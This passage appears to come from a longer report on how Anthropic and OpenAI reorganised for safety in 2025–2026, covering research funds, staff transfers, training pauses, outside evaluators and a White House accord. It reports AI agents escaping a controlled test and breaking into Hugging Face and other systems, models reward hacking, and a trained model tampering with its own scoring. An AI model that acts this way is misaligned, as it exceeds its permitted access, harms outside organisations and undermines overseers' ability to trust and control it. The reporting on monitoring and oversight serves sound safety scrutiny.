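The institute's original staff made up only about 1% of Anthropic's employees, but the company has been more generous with money. In June 2025 it planned to award 20 to 50 research grants of up to $50,000 each, or at most $2.5 million in total, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. A little over a year later it committed $200 million, 80 times that maximum, to outside research on how to help workers and share AI's benefits, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). This is a large sum for economists but less than 0.2% of what Anthropic expected to raise from its listing and the private share sale.

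Anthropic claimed in its agenda that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". One of its examples was Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software, rather than putting the model on general sale. The Frontier Red Team's research on cyberattacks contributed to that decision, which delayed income from Anthropic's best model. This is the clearest case of such research changing an important decision. But the institute was only about a month old at the time, and the Red Team would probably have given the same advice without it.

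Welfare research also led to decisions, though these required smaller sacrifices from Anthropic. Claude can end a conversation when a user is persistently abusive, which affects few users, and Anthropic stores the weights of old models, which costs little compared with training new ones.

A harder test is whether a lab changes its own conduct when its researchers find a problem. In its May agenda, the institute asked how people would become experts if AI took over the junior jobs in which they learn. In October, Anthropic's economists reported that the company was hiring a much smaller share of junior technical staff. If the institute had much influence over management, Anthropic might have decided to train more beginners than it needed. It has not announced such a plan, although the study's figures end in mid-2026 and would not show a later change.

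In October Anthropic also announced a fund that would hold 5% of its shares and might make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly. It cited AI's effect on jobs as one reason and wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed" than research, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The reasoning resembles the institute's, but Anthropic did not say the institute had proposed the fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, with no published rules on who could receive money or when. Anthropic will have given up little until the fund distributes something, and it made the announcement just before asking the public to buy its shares.

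The case for these posts is that AI can improve a great deal in months, while a new law or insurance system takes years, so someone has to start work before the danger is obvious. Only the labs know what their unreleased models can do. Anthropic also expects the institute's work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. This gives the researchers a way to influence the company without first persuading its executives.

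Albergotti noted in 2025 that critics had accused Anthropic of using talk of safety to gain power and raise its valuation. Publicity is probably one motive for all three labs, since each published or advertised this work but did much less to show how it affected its products. The research can still be useful. For example, a government planning unemployment insurance can use good data on lost jobs even if the company that collected it also wanted to look responsible.

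## Staff moved to safety and security after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies paused some training, and in September both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic had made its largest known transfer of staff to security in April, before it knew of any break-ins by its models.

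### The incidents

In July OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. By mid-August every major lab had reported a cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

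### Anthropic moves its engineers in April

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks) to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

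The 150 engineers were probably between 4% and 7% of Anthropic's staff, judging by its headcount before and after the transfer. The company did not say how many researchers moved with them.

The transfer came before Anthropic began looking for such incidents, which it did only in July, after OpenAI disclosed its own. In April, Anthropic's security team was worried that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, that employees were using very large numbers of autonomous agents, and that the company was adding infrastructure faster than it could protect it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer alongside the pauses that followed the incidents, so it is easy to mistake the transfer for a response to them.

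Anthropic already knew that something was going wrong in training. In February it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning (RL) training because the model was reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task). By spring the company was creating RL environments (practice tasks and the software that scores them) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

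To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic ran the same cyber simulations on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly. The experiment suggests that checking training tasks can prevent some of the behaviour that safety teams worry about most.

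Anthropic admitted that its April effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the July incidents happened. It had mainly prepared for attackers and for agents misbehaving on its own systems.

In mid-July, Anthropic was also recruiting 32 safety and security specialists, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026). Their job was to stop people from using Claude for weapons, cybercrime or fraud, which is a different problem from a model acting without permission.

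### The training pauses

OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks before publishing *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July. In limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused RL training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Another pause followed later that month.

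OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. It now requires automated monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule could matter more than whom safety staff report to, because even those who report to research executives don't have to persuade them before the work stops.

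OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This commitment should be harder to neglect than the computing power OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team, because researchers can't run the work without the monitoring. But outsiders still have no independent evidence for the estimate.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it had slowed Astra's release on 7 August for the second reason, and Astra had played no part in the attack. This delay is therefore a better example of acting on a forecast than the RL pause. But it came only weeks after the attack, which had probably made OpenAI's managers more cautious in general.

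When OpenAI announced its RL pause on 18 August, Anthropic claimed that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, Axios reported. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and suspended higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It described these as changes from the past month, so some of the pauses had probably begun before it made the claim about its guardrails. In February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, so the August pauses were new decisions about a particular problem rather than applications of that promise.

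### Access to weights and research since 2025

Both companies had started restricting their own employees' access a year earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. The measures included requiring a second person's approval for some access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. That July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was letting fewer employees see its most sensitive algorithms and new projects, and had introduced fingerprint checks and blocked unapproved internet connections. OpenAI had reportedly sped up these measures after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building that model partly by copying ChatGPT's answers.

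The 2025 restrictions were mostly aimed at people, such as spies and employees who might take secrets to a rival. In 2026 Anthropic also reduced the number of automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. An agent usually has the same access as its account, so an unneeded permission increases what both a thief and a misbehaving agent can reach. OpenAI likewise reduced standing privileges and isolated its research workloads more strictly.

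OpenAI's 2025 rules did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, although they may not have covered the systems where OpenAI was running tests. A lab also doesn't need to believe in AGI to protect its secrets from spies. A drug company would restrict access to a valuable formula for much the same reasons.

### Outside evaluators

Amodei promised on 12 September to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access" too. Outside evaluators usually test a model when it is nearly finished. Someone with an employee's access could also watch its training, ask staff about their doubts and see whether managers followed the company's safety rules.

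Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

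The same day, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter arguing that such evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs. Accenture appears not to meet this standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which takes no money from AI companies. But The Straits Times noted that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

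There is no clear public sign that Accenture's evaluators have started work, and it is unclear whether METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research counted towards Amodei's promise.

OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement before Altman's promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each had one researcher on site studying OpenAI's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not reveal what OpenAI had removed. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

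The agreements of 16 November are better in some ways. Apollo Research will stay much longer, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. But each of the four assessors has a narrow task.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to freely |
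| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An argument about whether to delay a model might appear only in those messages. As thezvi observed, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer to checking this, because OpenAI intends to share how test results affect its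 release decisions.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, who it said can ask to speak to other employees. AI companies also worry, with reason, that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Still, OpenAI has so far agreed to give them much less access than an employee has. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for the investigators of the July attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

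### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page document asks each company to have:

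- technical and operational controls that monitor what its models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they enter other systems without permission;
- an internal team with the authority to check those controls and get problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the internal and external reviewers' reports.

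This resembles the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outside auditor added. The board committee could be especially useful at a company whose safety staff report to research executives, since bad news would have another way to reach the directors. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can largely decide what counts as compliance.

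OpenAI seems to be the only signatory that has publicly tied a particular step to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as writing that its November assessments supported its commitments. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may not quite qualify as a committee of the company's board, as the accord uses the term. Anthropic chose Accenture before it signed. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have announced changes to comply. They may already have had some of the controls, but outsiders can't tell.

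Even a company that follows the accord exactly may learn less from its tests than it hopes. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model will behave elsewhere (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An independent auditor would have the same difficulty as the company's own staff.

### Forecasts and reactions

From their own explanations, the companies seem to have made these changes partly because they expect AGI and partly in response to the incidents. If the expectation of AGI were the main reason, the largest changes should have come before the incidents.

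| When | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic tightened security around its weights | What Claude Opus 4 might be able to do |
| April 2026 | Anthropic moved about 150 engineers | Likely attackers and the growing use of agents |
| April 2026 | Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments | Faults it had found in training |
| By 20 July 2026 | OpenAI suspended internal access to a model | Failures in internal use |
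| Summer 2026 | OpenAI paused RL training | The July attack and Astra's possible abilities |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI slowed Astra | Astra's possible hacking ability |
| August 2026 | Anthropic paused evaluations and some RL | Its July incidents |

Most pauses in training and testing came after someone had found a fault. The clearest cases of acting early are Anthropic's two security efforts and OpenAI's delay of Astra. All three depended on what existing models, or models close to release, could do, so a manager who expected AI progress to stop in 2027 might still have protected Mythos from theft.

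Anthropic's transfer in April is the best evidence that a lab reorganised for safety because of a forecast. Stopping most new features for weeks is a real sacrifice for a company competing for business customers. But any company about to list its shares also has good reason to prevent the theft of its most valuable property. Anthropic described the transfer in the same post where it explained its incidents, when it would have wanted to show that it had acted early.

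The September promises were probably more a response to outside pressure. Amodei made his after researchers left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI named its assessors the same week California sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Companies under such pressure have reason to offer voluntary oversight before a court or legislature imposes something stricter.

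In April, Anthropic's security team correctly expected agents to become more dangerous, and the company stopped much of its other work to prepare. But it left outside evaluations largely unprotected until July, when it found that its models had already broken into real systems during those evaluations.
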